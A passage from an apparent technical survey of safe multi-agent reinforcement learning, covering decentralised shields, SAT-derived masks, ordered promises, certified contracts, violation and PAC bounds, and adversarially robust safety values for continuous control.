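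The masks still had little effect on reward in most tests. On the grid maps, agents with separate masks usually earned about as much as those with a central shield, though on one map with random starting positions they earned 80.3 instead of 88.4. No shielded agent violated the specification, while unshielded agents had up to 12.3 violations per 100 test episodes. In the momentum task, agents that could see positions but not speeds did better with separate masks. From fixed starting positions, they earned 82.8 with separate masks, 70.9 with the central shield, and 67.8 without a shield, when they also had 34.3 violations.

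In later work, Melcer and colleagues suggest why a less permissive shield might help. A central shield may allow an action at one moment and block it the next, depending on what the teammate chose, so to an agent that learns alone, the environment seems to keep changing. A separate mask is easier to learn with because it depends only on information the agent has.

The method removes the need for communication, but its computation still grows with the number of agents because it starts from a central shield. Even with two agents, the central shields had 71,130 states in the grid world and 170,348 in the momentum task before duplicate and unreachable states were removed. A mistake in the environment model also carries over to every agent's mask. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones.

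### Teammates who see different things

The 2022 method assumes that all agents see the same safety-relevant information, which is not true of robots with limited-range cameras. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops this assumption. If two states look the same to an agent, its mask must be the same in both, so the mask can contain only actions that are allowed in both.

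Fixing one agent's action can leave another agent with no action it knows is safe. In the paper's example, two agents each choose between two actions, $a_0$ and $a_1$. They must choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other, but only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the designer fixes agent 1's action at $a_0$, agent 2 cannot know whether to choose $a_0$ or $a_1$. If the designer fixes agent 2's action at $a_0$ instead, agent 1 can keep the team safe by choosing $a_0$ in the first state and $a_1$ in the second.

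The masks for different states therefore have to fit together, and trying every combination takes exponential time. Melcer and colleagues write the requirements as a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values that satisfy a formula. The formula requires three things:

- The program chooses exactly one safe set of masks for each state.
- If the masks chosen for a state exclude an action for some agent, the agent may not take it after any observation it could make in that state.
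- Every agent has at least one allowed action after every observation.

The general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. The method always stops, but it sometimes reports failure when a shield exists.

In the hardest test, two robots on a small grid had to move at every step and could see only the adjacent cells. Each had a flashlight that could reveal the other robot up to five cells away for one step and then had to recharge. The earlier method could not produce a shield for this task, but the SAT solver could. The table gives average rewards, with violations per 100 episodes in brackets for the unshielded robots. The "one-step memory" shields also use the previous observation and action.

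| Grid and recharge time | Separate masks, no memory | Separate masks, one-step memory | Central shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6, 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6 × 6, 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 × 10, 2 steps | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
| 10 × 10, 3 steps | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 (9.3) |

On the small grid, staying safe without communication greatly reduced the robots' reward, and the loss was larger when they had to wait longer between observations. Memory recovered part of the loss, because a robot that has just seen its teammate can rule out some of the teammate's possible positions one step later. On the larger grid, the robots with memory earned the most, but the results for the central shield and the unshielded robots varied so much between runs that the comparison is weak.

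In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) give local shields a longer memory. The designer writes a short program, with branches and loops, that lists which sets of joint positions are safe at each step. Their software uses this program to build one shield for the whole team and then a local version for each agent. The local version tracks all the states that the team shield could be in, given what the agent has seen, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

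In the first example, two blind agents must reach their targets without colliding. A mask without memory would have to allow the same actions at every step, because the agents' observations never change. With memory, the local shields can follow a sequence of three joint positions, and the model checker PRISM confirms that the agents never collide.

Yang and Yoshida then tested two general specifications on random grids with obstacles. The simple one requires only that the next joint position be safe, and the detailed one has a separate branch for each combination of observations. The robots chose at random among the allowed actions. A shield "fails" when there is no action it can guarantee to be safe.

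| 4 × 4 grid | Collided without shield | Reached targets, simple | Reached targets, detailed | Shield failed, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 robots, view of 2 cells | 72.7% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 robots, blind | 72.7% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 robots, view of 2 cells | 96.9% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 robots, view of 1 cell | 96.9% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

No shielded run ended in a collision, although the tests did not count two robots swapping cells as colliding. The simple specification mostly made the robots stand still, while the detailed one let them move. Because of the failures, the detailed specification's zero collisions do not fully guarantee safety, and a real robot would need a fallback when failures occur. A likely cause is that the software picks the largest safe masks for each combination of observations separately. If one robot cannot tell two combinations apart,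 its masks for them may have no action in common, even when smaller masks would share one. The SAT method avoids this by choosing all the masks together.

### Promises in a fixed order

All the methods so far that work without communication start from a shield or model of the whole team. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by computing each agent's shield from only the part of the game that the agent can see. Their main example is a line of ten cars, in which the front car follows a random pattern and the other nine learn. Each learning car sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and must keep this gap above 0 and below 200 metres.

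Without assumptions about the car behind, no shield can guarantee that most of the cars keep a safe distance from the car in front. A car cannot prevent the one behind from hitting it, and a crash would leave it damaged, stationary and unable to keep its distance. But if the car behind has a shield that guarantees it never causes a crash, the shield of the car ahead of it can ignore this possibility. Brorholt and colleagues point out that human drivers reason the same way.

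Each agent $i$ has a promise $\varphi_i$, and the promises have a fixed order. Agent 1's shield must keep $\varphi_1$ whatever the other agents do. The shield of each later agent $i$ must keep $\varphi_i$ in a smaller game, from which the program has removed every action that could break $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_{i-1}$. In the platoon, agent 1 is the rearmost car, which relies on no other car, and every other car relies on the cars behind it. If all the shields exist and are compatible, the team keeps all the promises.

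The order prevents circular reasoning. If each machine's shield relied on the other machine to prevent overloads, both shields would allow "high", and the line would overload.

Computing the shields separately is much faster. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for two learning cars, but stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3 per cent complete. When they reduced the largest permitted gap from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine cars could use a copy of it.

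The promises also simplify learning. Once no car can be hit from behind, what a car sees depends only on the cars ahead. The cars can therefore learn one at a time from front to back, starting with the car just behind the front one. This is the reverse of the order of the promises. When a car starts to learn, every car that affects it already has its final policy, so it does not have to adapt to teammates that are still changing. Brorholt and colleagues call this cascading learning.

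The score is the sum of all gaps between cars over 100 seconds, so a tighter platoon has a lower score. Shielded cars that acted at random scored 71,871, or roughly 80 metres per gap. Cascading learning reduced this to 26,435, or about 29 metres per gap. A single shielded policy that chose actions for all nine cars hardly improved on random behaviour, probably because there were too many joint states and actions to learn.

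Unshielded cars trained with MAPPO and a penalty for unsafe gaps often had costs above 100,000, mostly from penalties. The best MAPPO policy had a cost of 16,854, lower than that of cascading learning, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. Brorholt and colleagues tuned the penalty but otherwise used MAPPO's default settings, so these results are not strong evidence of the best MAPPO could do.

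The second example is a chemical plant with ten storage units that feed one another. Each agent controls the inflow to one unit and sees only that unit's volume and a timer. No unit may overflow, and the two that supply consumers must not run empty. For at least one of those two, a shield can guarantee this only if the units feeding that unit do not run empty either, so every shield must keep its unit's volume above 0 and below 50 litres. The shields took less than a second to compute. Cascading learning reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy and 291 for the best MAPPO policy.

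One weakness of cascading learning, not visible in these results, is that each agent minimises only its own cost, even when accepting a slightly higher cost would lower the others' costs by much more. Brorholt and colleagues prove that if each agent finds a unique best policy, the resulting policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no change can lower one agent's cost without raising another's. The team's total cost may still be far from the lowest possible. The method also works only if the agents' influence on one another has no cycles, and the designer has to find the promises by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art".

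### Contracts that agents keep together

Some teams have no natural order. In RWARE, a simulated warehouse, an empty robot must not keep blocking a robot that carries a requested shelf. Whether the empty robot can get out of the way may depend on what the other robot does in the same step, so each has to rely on the other. Adalat and colleagues allow this mutual reliance by checking all the promises at once.

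They call a set of promises, one per agent, a contract. A program certifies a contract if it passes two tests. The promises must together imply the team's safety specification, and the agents must be able to keep all of them from the start. For the second test, the program adds to each state a record of whether any promise has been broken. It starts with the set $W_0$ of all these extended states and repeatedly removes those from which the team cannot be sure of keeping its promises. A state $x$ stays in the next set $W_{k+1}$ if no promise is broken in $x$ and there are non-empty masks $R_1, \dots, R_n$ such that

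$$\text{every joint action in } R_1 \times \dots \times R_n \text{ leads only to states in } W_k.$$

The program stops when a round removes nothing. If the starting state is still in the set, the program certifies the contract and gives each agent its mask. The agents can rely on one another without circular reasoning because the program has checked every combination of actions that the masks allow, including the one that would overload the power line.

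A contract passes this test whenever a central controller could keep all the promises, because masks that allow only one action each also count. When several sets of masks are possible, the program picks the one with the most allowed actions. In the modified power-line game, "never both high" on its own permits two equally large sets of masks, and a rule that ignores rewards would have to choose between them. A contract in which machine 2 promises to run low leaves only the better set.

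In Pressure Plate, another test environment, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through the doors to reach a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. With cautious masks, it never gets there, because it can't go through a door when a teammate might step off a plate and trap it. In the certified contract, both door holders promise not to leave their plates, so the runner can pass. This contract would also work with promises in a fixed order, since the holders can keep theirs whatever the runner does.

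### Choosing a contract by its reward

The power line has at least two certified contracts: one in which machine 2 stays low, worth 3.5, and one in which machine 1 stays low, worth 3. Both are safe, so the choice between them depends only on reward. Adalat and colleagues compute a library of certified contracts in advance and let a bandit algorithm choose among them during training. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown rewards and has to balance trying options against using the best one so far.

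The agents train under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the algorithm records the team's average reward. It tries each contract once and then picks the one with the highest score,

$$\hat\mu_C + \beta\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+\max\{1, N\})}{N_C}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_C$ is the average reward under contract $C$, with recent blocks counting for more because the agents keep improving, so a contract that did badly at first may do well later. $N_C$ is the number of blocks under that contract, discounted in the same way, and $N$ is the total for all contracts. The second term favours contracts that the team has not used lately, and $\beta$ sets how strongly.

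Every contract in the library is certified, so the search cannot cause a violation as long as the agents switch contracts only between episodes. Adalat and colleagues also prove that the best safe policy stays available if at least one contract in the library permits it, but they do not prove that the bandit algorithm will find that contract.

They tested the method in six environments, with three runs of a million steps for each setting. In Pressure Plate, RWARE and Connector, a routing task on a grid, no set of cautious masks could enforce the safety rule itself. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more than agents with cautious masks and approached the reward of a shielded policy that chose for the whole team. Adalat and colleagues published the rewards as curves. They also counted the contracts:

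| Environment | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Kept contracts stricter than the safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland (trains on a single track) | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Pressure Plate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RWARE | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

The last column suggests that the bandit algorithm had few contracts to choose from. Pressure Plate had only one certified contract, and no other environment had more than two that were stricter than the safety rule. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the contracts than for the method of choosing among them.

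The experiments also provide little evidence about larger teams. The program checks a contract against the joint states of the whole team, so its computation grows exponentially with the number of agents, and all six environments had only two or three learning agents. The car platoon was a smaller version of the one from Brorholt and colleagues, with two learning cars instead of nine, speeds between 0 and 2 instead of −10 and 20, and a largest gap of 20 instead of 200. Promises in a fixed order remain the better option for a long line of cars. Contracts are more useful for small teams whose members depend on each other in both directions, or when the designer does not know which promises to ask for.

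### When a teammate ignores its shield

If machine 2's shield breaks and machine 2 runs high, the line still cannot overload under cautious masks, because machine 1 runs low. Under a contract that requires machine 2 to stay low, machine 1 may be running high when the shield breaks, in which case the line overloads at once. The extra reward of 0.5 therefore depends on machine 2's shield, which machine 1 does not control.

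The masks of Melcer and colleagues depend on teammates in the same way, and their 2024 paper explicitly assumes that all agents follow the protocol. A central shield depends less on the agents choosing safe actions, because it replaces unsafe ones, but the agents still have to carry out the actions it sends back.

With ordered promises, a broken shield can affect only the guarantees of agents later in the order. If the rearmost car hits the one in front, the guarantees of all the cars ahead may fail, but if a car near the front breaks its promise, the cars behind it keep their guarantees because their shields don't depend on that promise. In a contract, each agent may rely on all the others, so one broken promise can invalidate every agent's guarantee.

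The agents must also agree on which contract is in force. If machine 1 follows the contract in which machine 2 stays low, while machine 2 follows the one in which machine 1 stays low, both may run high even though each does what its contract requires of it. Adalat and colleagues therefore let the agents communicate between episodes to confirm the current contract. The agents don't need to communicate during an episode, as long as each can work out its mask from what it observes.

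A designer who doubts that a teammate will follow its shield can stop assuming that it will and treat the teammate as part of the environment. Brorholt and colleagues treat the front car this way. No shield restricts its acceleration, so the cars behind it keep a gap large enough to be safe whatever it does. In the power line example, the same caution means that machine 1 always runs low and the team's reward is at most 3.

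## Learning which actions are unsafe when the game is unknown

A designer who cannot list the possible transitions of a game cannot compute a shield in advance, so the agent has to learn which actions are dangerous. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) presents a method for this, designed for a single agent and extended in an appendix to a game against an adversary. Both players choose at the same time, and the adversary tries to lower the agent's reward and drive it into unsafe states. At the start, the agent knows neither which states are unsafe nor which actions lead to them, so it will do some harm while it learns, but Xiong and colleagues prove a limit on the total harm.

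### Counting violations step by step

Every state $s$ has a cost $c(s)$ between 0 and 1, and it is unsafe if this cost exceeds a limit $\tau$. The agent learns about the cost only by visiting the state, where it receives a noisy measurement. The players play $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. If $s_h^k$ is the state at step $h$ of episode $k$, the step-wise violation is

$$C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\{c(s_h^k) - \tau,\ 0\}.$$

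A step below the limit counts as zero, so it cannot offset a step above it. Under an average-cost limit it can. Take two runs of four steps with $\tau = 0.5$:

| Costs at the four steps | Total cost minus the permitted 2 | Step-wise violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first run has the better total, although it contains the only unsafe state. The step-wise violation is zero only if the agent never enters an unsafe state. But it is still a sum, so four steps that each exceed the limit by 0.1 count as much as one step that exceeds it by 0.4.

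### How the agent finds the unsafe actions

To compute a shield, a program works backwards once from the unsafe states of a known model. The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues repeats this calculation before every episode, using only what the agent has seen so far:

1. For each state, average the measured costs and subtract a margin that shrinks with the number of visits $N(s)$:
$$\bar c(s) = \hat c(s) - \sqrt{\frac{2\log(SK/\delta)}{N(s)}}.$$
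Here $S$ is the number of states and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. Treat a state as unsafe only if $\bar c(s)$ is still above $\tau$. These states form the set $U_H$.
2. Look up $\Delta_h(s,a,b)$, the set of next states that the agent has seen after its action $a$ and the adversary's action $b$ in state $s$ at step $h$. All these sets start empty.
3. Work backwards from the last step and mark the states in which every action has some reply that has led to a marked state:
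$$U_h = U_{h+1} \cup \{\, s : \text{for every } a \text{ there is a } b \text{ with } \Delta_h(s,a,b) \cap U_{h+1} \neq \emptyset \,\}.$$
4. In every unmarked state, remove each action $a$ for which $\Delta_h(s,a,b)$ contains a state in $U_{h+1}$ for at least one reply $b$.
5. Estimate the transition probabilities from counts and compute the value of each pair of actions, with a bonus for pairs that the agent has rarely tried. Give the removed actions a value of minus infinity and solve the one-shot zero-sum game in each state, which yields a policy that may randomise among the remaining actions.
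6. Play one episode with this policy, then add the new costs and next states to the record.

In a marked state, no action looks safe, so the agent may choose any of them.

The algorithm treats everything as safe until it has evidence otherwise, whereas a shield blocks whatever might be unsafe under its model. An agent without a model could not use the shield's rule, because it would have to block every action and would learn nothing. Starting from the assumption of safety also means that, with high probability, all the marked states are dangerous, so the agent never loses a good policy to excessive caution. This holds if the transitions are the same at every step. If they change during an episode, the formula for $U_h$ is slightly too strict, because it also includes states that become dangerous only at a later step.

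The warehouse example shows how much harm this learning can involve. The shortcut leads up a ramp. If the robot skids or brakes there, it ends up in the corner, where it crashes if the forklift picks the same side. Suppose the robot recognises a crash at once and the forklift always picks the same side as the robot.

On its first visit to the corner, the robot goes left and crashes. The algorithm removes "left", but "right" still looks safe because the robot has never tried it. On the second visit, the robot goes right and crashes again, and the algorithm marks the corner as unsafe. It marks the ramp as unsafe only when the robot has reached the corner both by driving and by braking, which may take a third crash. It removes the shortcut only after that. The robot has crashed two or three times to learn what a shield computes from the model without any crashes. The real algorithm also keeps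 a separate record for each step of the episode, so the robot may have to relearn this for every step at which it can be on the ramp.

Noisy measurements also delay the algorithm in recognizing unsafe actions. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.5. With the warehouse's six states, 1,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin in step 1 falls below 0.5 only after 94 measurements. Until then, the algorithm treats the crash as safe, even if the measurements average exactly 1. The margin is this wide because the theory allows measurement errors as large as the costs themselves. A designer whose robot can reliably detect a crash could do without the margin.

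### The limit on total harm

Let $A$ and $B$ be the numbers of actions of the agent and the adversary, and let $T = KH$ be the total number of steps. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the step-wise violation is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{ST} + S^2ABH^2,$$

leaving out logarithms. This requires that some policy can keep the agent safe from the starting state against every adversary.

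The second term covers surprises, which are steps that lead to a next state the agent has not seen after that pair of actions. Every surprise adds an entry to the record, which can hold at most $S$ next states for each of the $SABH$ combinations of state, actions and step. So at most $S^2ABH$ episodes can contain a surprise, and the violation in each is at most $H$.

The first term covers the episodes without a surprise, in which the agent visits only states that it considers safe. Such a state may still exceed the limit, but with high probability by no more than twice the margin from step 1. The margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, so the total excess for each state grows roughly as $\sqrt{N(s)}$. Over all $S$ states and $T$ steps, the sum is at most of order $\sqrt{ST}$, so the average violation per step from these episodes tends to zero as $T$ grows.

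The limit is very loose for a real machine. With 25 states, four actions for each player and ten steps per episode, the second term is a million. No episode can have a violation above 10, so the limit is uninformative for the first 100,000 episodes. The same counting argument gives a tighter limit if each pair of actions has only a few possible outcomes. With at most two outcomes, the second term falls to 80,000, but the limit is still uninformative for the first 8,000 episodes.

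An adversary can also withhold a dangerous reply for as long as it likes, whereas in a single-agent problem the common outcomes appear early by chance. On the power line, machine 2 could run low for a million steps while machine 1 runs high, then switch to high. The bound covers the resulting overload because it is a single surprise, but it doesn't give a time after which machine 1 can safely run high.

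For a single agent, Xiong and colleagues also prove a bound that hardly grows with time. If the cost of every unsafe state exceeds the safety limit by at least $g$, the agent needs on the order of $1/g^2$ visits to recognise such a state, and the first term of the bound becomes $S/g$. The argument concerns only the cost estimates, so it should carry over to games, although their theorem for games does not include this bound.

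### The limit on lost reward

The second guarantee concerns regret, the total amount by which the agent's rewards fall short of what the best safe policy secures against a worst-case adversary. The theorem gives a bound of order $H^3\sqrt{SABT}$, but its proof arrives at

$$\sqrt{H^3SABT}.$$

For ten-step episodes, the factor for $H$ is 1,000 in the theorem and about 32 in the proof. Adding up the bonuses in step 5 gives the proof's version, so the theorem probably has a misplaced root. The theorem's bound is still true because it is larger. The proof assumes that the adversary responds to each of the agent's policies by minimising the agent's reward. The limit on violations holds without this assumption, because the count of surprises is valid whatever the adversary does.

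Xiong and colleagues also show that no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{ST}$ rate in general. In their counterexample, a single agent chooses among many rooms, which is equivalent to a game whose adversary has only one action. One room is safe but gives no reward, and all the others give a reward of 1 per step. In one version, every rewarding room is slightly above the cost limit. In each of the other versions, one rewarding room is safe. An agent that seeks reward has to test these rooms, and if the excess is small, noise hides it for a long time. With the excess set to about $\sqrt{S/T}$, any algorithm that keeps regret low in every version does harm of the order of $\sqrt{ST}$ in the first version. An agent could avoid this harm by staying in the room without reward, but it would then earn nothing even in the versions where a rewarding room is safe.

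A low total also does not certify the policy of any particular episode. For a single agent, Xiong and colleagues offer a second algorithm that explores without rewards and stops when it has enough data. For any reward function supplied afterward, it yields a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's and whose expected violation is at most $\varepsilon$. This works because an outcome that the agent has not seen in $N$ attempts is probably rare. The reasoning does not transfer directly to a game, because the adversary may be holding back a reply it has not yet used.

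### Why some harm is unavoidable without prior knowledge

Suppose an agent must press one of two unmarked switches, one of which overloads the power line. Because it has no information before its first move, any rule it follows has at least an even chance of choosing the wrong switch in at least one of the two possible cases. Xiong and colleagues therefore do not aim for zero violations. An agent that starts with some knowledge can do better, and they describe earlier single-agent work that relies on three kinds of prior knowledge.

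The first is knowledge of which transitions are possible. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) assume that part of the graph of states and actions is known. If the designer knows every possible transition and every unsafe state, a program can compute the safe set before learning starts, as is done when building a shield. The agent then has to learn only the transition probabilities and rewards.

Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) assume that the agent knows a safe action for every state. This rules out states like the ramp, where no action is certain to avoid harm. The agent can always take the known safe action, but before it tries a new one, it must infer that the new action is safe from the results of actions it has already tried. It can do this if, for example, costs depend in a simple way on known features of the actions. Without such a link, the agent can only keep taking the action it already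 knows is safe.

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) start from a known safe policy, and their agent explores with zero *expected* violation. This approach suits limits on average cost, because an agent whose policy stays well below the limit can try small experiments without exceeding it. An agent that must avoid every unsafe state has no such margin. For example, a warehouse robot may know that it is safe to wait in the dock, but it can't infer from this whether the hall outside is safe.

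### What the experiments tested

All the experiments of Xiong and colleagues involve a single agent, so the results don't show how the game algorithm performs. The main test used a grid with 25 states and four directions of movement over 20,000 episodes, with costs of 0 or 1. Their algorithm's reward converged to the highest that a safe policy can earn. A standard algorithm without constraints converged to a higher reward because it did not account for safety, and three algorithms with average-cost limits converged to policies with low expected violation. These results support the distinction between limiting an average and avoiding unsafe states, but they are little evidence about larger problems. Xiong and colleagues kept the grid small because one of the competing algorithms has to solve a large linear programme in every episode.

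In a game, the agent would also have to discover the adversary's replies. A useful test would let the adversary withhold its most harmful reply until late in training, because the violation bound covers this case but a simulation with a random opponent would rarely produce it.

### Learning a game to a stated accuracy

Researchers have also studied how much experience players need before they can act well in an unknown game. A learning algorithm is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if, with probability at least $1-p$, it returns strategies whose values are within $\varepsilon$ of the best. This guarantee applies only to the returned strategies and does not limit harm during learning.

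Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026) explain in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* that a PAC guarantee against a real adversary is impossible in some games. In their games, one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. Suppose the preventing player moves first and can end the game at once by letting the other player reach the target. If it does so in every practice game, the other player never sees the rest of the game and cannot learn how to play it. Regret and violation bounds do not have this problem, because an adversary that withholds its best move also gives up the harm that move could have done.

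Asadi and colleagues therefore let both players learn together in a simulator. The players run separate algorithms without communicating, and each sees the state only on its own turn. Even then, learning is impossible in general without further knowledge, because the target may be reachable only after an enormous number of steps. The researchers assume a known limit $L$ on the "expected conditional distance". Each strategy of the preventing player has an average number of steps to the target, counting only the runs that reach it, when the other player uses the fastest of its best replies. The expected conditional distance is the largest of these averages.

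Their example matters for safety if the target is a crash and the agent is the player trying to prevent it. The agent can accept an 80 per cent chance of a crash now and be safe for ever if it survives, or it can wait and face a 0.1 per cent chance at every step. Over 100 steps, waiting carries a risk of only 9.5 per cent, so an agent that looks 100 steps ahead will wait, even though waiting for ever leads to a crash with probability one. The parameter is 1,001 in this game, so a learner that uses it looks much further ahead.

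The algorithm learns backwards from the last step. At each combination of state and step, it tries the actions repeatedly and keeps one that is good enough. It also treats combinations that the players have not explored as extra targets, so that both have a reason to go there. The number of moves and resets in the simulator is at most of the order of

$$\frac{|S|^3\,|A|\,L^7}{\varepsilon^{10}},$$

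leaving out logarithms. Halving the permitted error multiplies this by 1,024. For the four-state example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it comes to about $10^{33}$, so the result establishes that learning is possible in principle and is no guide to practice. It does not protect the agent during learning either. The players seek out unexplored situations whatever happens there, and the player that wants to reach the target will cause as many simulated crashes as it can.

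He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, study two players who choose at the same time and may have partly shared interests. A single learner controls both of them. It knows the rewards and the possible transitions but not the probabilities, and it keeps a set of all the probabilities that fit its data. When this set is small enough, it looks for policies that are an approximate Nash equilibrium for every member of the set. If it finds none, it reports that the game has no exact equilibrium in stationary policies. With horizon $H$, largest reward $R$ and $|A|$ joint actions, the learner needs at most on the order of

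$$\frac{R^2H^4|S|^2|A|}{p_{\text{reach}}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

sample runs, again without logarithms. The number $p_{\text{reach}}$ describes how easily the players can reach the most remote combination of state and joint action if they cooperate.

In tests on six small games, the learner found the correct value wherever an equilibrium existed. It needed 6.9 million runs for a traffic-merging game, compared with 7.0 million when joint actions were chosen at random. For a game in which the players had to coordinate over several steps, it needed 43 million runs instead of 730 million, because it steers both players towards joint actions they have rarely tried.

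This steering offers no protection during learning. The learner has to repeatedly sample every combination of state and joint action that affects the result, including those that cause a collision. "Robust" here means tolerant of errors in the estimated probabilities. The learner does already have the list of possible transitions that a zero-risk shield needs. If the designer also labelled the unsafe states, a program could remove the dangerous joint actions before sampling begins, provided that the players can still reach every remaining combination. He and Parker do not include this step.

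An earlier algorithm by Wen and Topcu from 2016 comes closer to this. It builds on R-Max and applies to turn-based games with a temporal-logic specification and an unknown reward. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that it must be given the possible transitions in advance, so a program can compute the winning regions, the states from which the agent can satisfy the specification, before learning begins. If the specification forbids unsafe states, the agent can then avoid them while it learns, as with a shield. The PAC guarantee covers only the learned strategy. According to Asadi and colleagues, the guarantee also assumes that both players share one learning algorithm and all their information, which a real adversary would not agree to.

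## Continuous control against a learned worst-case opponent

The methods that guarantee safety on every run need a list of the game's states, which nobody can write for a walking robot. Engineers instead use equations of motion or a simulator, and treat whatever they cannot predict, such as a push, a slippery floor or a simulator error, as the move of an opponent whose goal is to make the robot fail. The opponent picks every uncertain outcome within limits that the designer sets, so the game no longer involves chance.

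### The safety value of a state

The designer first chooses a safety margin $g(x)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative exactly when state $x$ is unsafe. At each step the controller picks an action $u$. The opponent sees it and picks a disturbance $d$, and the state becomes $f(x,u,d)$. The safety value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin along the whole run when the controller plays best and the opponent plays worst. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, use the recursion

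$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_u \min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

The safe set consists of the states where $V(x)$ is at least zero. Because the value is a minimum rather than a sum, a long safe stretch cannot make up for one unsafe moment.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall. At each step it moves forward by its current speed. Braking then lowers the speed by 2, while the opponent can raise it by up to 1, and the speed never drops below zero. The margin is the distance to the wall in metres, so a negative margin means a crash. The table shows a robot that starts 5 metres away at speed 3 and brakes at every step while the opponent raises its speed. The values are computed from the last row upwards.

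| Step | Distance | Speed | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | min{5, −1} = −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | min{2, −1} = −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | min{0, −1} = −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The robot is outside the safe set at 5 metres, although without the opponent it would stop 1 metre short of the wall. From 7 metres at the same speed, its value is 1 even with the opponent. But if it coasts for one step, the opponent can bring it to 4 metres at speed 4, where the value is −6. Coasting is therefore unsafe even though the state is safe, so a safety filter, the usual name for a shield in robotics, would make the robot brake.

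A program can compute $V$ on a grid of states, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit at five or six variables. An accurate model of a drone needs 12 variables, and an accurate model of a walking robot needs 30 to 50.

Learning methods approximate $V$ with a neural network, usually in a discounted form:

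$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \max_u \min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

With exact calculations, repeated updates of this equation converge to a single solution. The discount also makes distant danger count for less, which can make an unsafe state look safe. A robot 9 metres from the wall at speed 4 will end up 1 metre past it, so its true value is −1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ its discounted value is about +0.86, which would wrongly place it in the safe set. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the value is about −0.80, which correctly places it outside.

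### Attacks on safety and attacks on reward

An opponent that wants a crash will push the robot differently from one that wants it to finish late. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, train a controller against both. Inside the safe set, the controller should earn the highest worst-case reward, using only actions that are sure to keep it there. Outside the safe set, it should ignore reward and maximise its safety value. The exact version of their method improves two policies in turn:

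1. For every state, compute the safety value of the current safety policy against its worst opponent.
2. In each state, switch the safety policy to the action with the highest worst-case safety value.
3. Compute the reward of the task policy against its worst opponent.
4. Improve the task policy. Where the safety policy can keep the robot safe, solve a one-shot game as in minimax-Q, with only the safe actions. Everywhere else, copy the safety policy.

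Li and colleagues prove that both policies converge to the best possible ones if the game has finitely many states and actions and no chance events. The proof also assumes a discount factor close enough to 1 to avoid errors like the one at 9 metres. The set of states that the method treats as safe grows from round to round and, with exact values, never includes an unsafe state. By contrast, the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues treats everything as safe until it has evidence of danger.

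For continuous control, Li and colleagues replace the tables with neural networks in an algorithm called DRAC. Separate networks represent the two policies, their two opponents, and the values of reward and safety. Another network sets a Lagrange multiplier for each state, up to a maximum. This replaces the ban on unsafe actions in step 4 with a penalty of limited weight, and the convergence theorem does not cover this version. If the safety network overestimates a value or the learned opponent fails to find the most harmful disturbance, the controller may leave the safe set without warning.

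The experiments tested DRAC on three simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. A cart had to reach a target while keeping a pole within 0.2 radians of upright, a car had to follow a track without crossing its boundaries, and a two-legged walker had to keep its torso upright and within a range of heights. SAC-Lag and RAC, two safe-learning methods trained without disturbances, stayed safe in undisturbed tests but broke the constraints under attack. Only DRAC and a variant of it trained without the opponent that attacks reward stayed safe in every test, and DRAC earned considerably more reward than the variant.

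These tests used the attackers that DRAC had learned during its own training, so only DRAC had trained against them. A harder test would be to freeze the finished controller and train a new opponent to beat it, as Littman did with the soccer players.

### Checking every disturbance before acting

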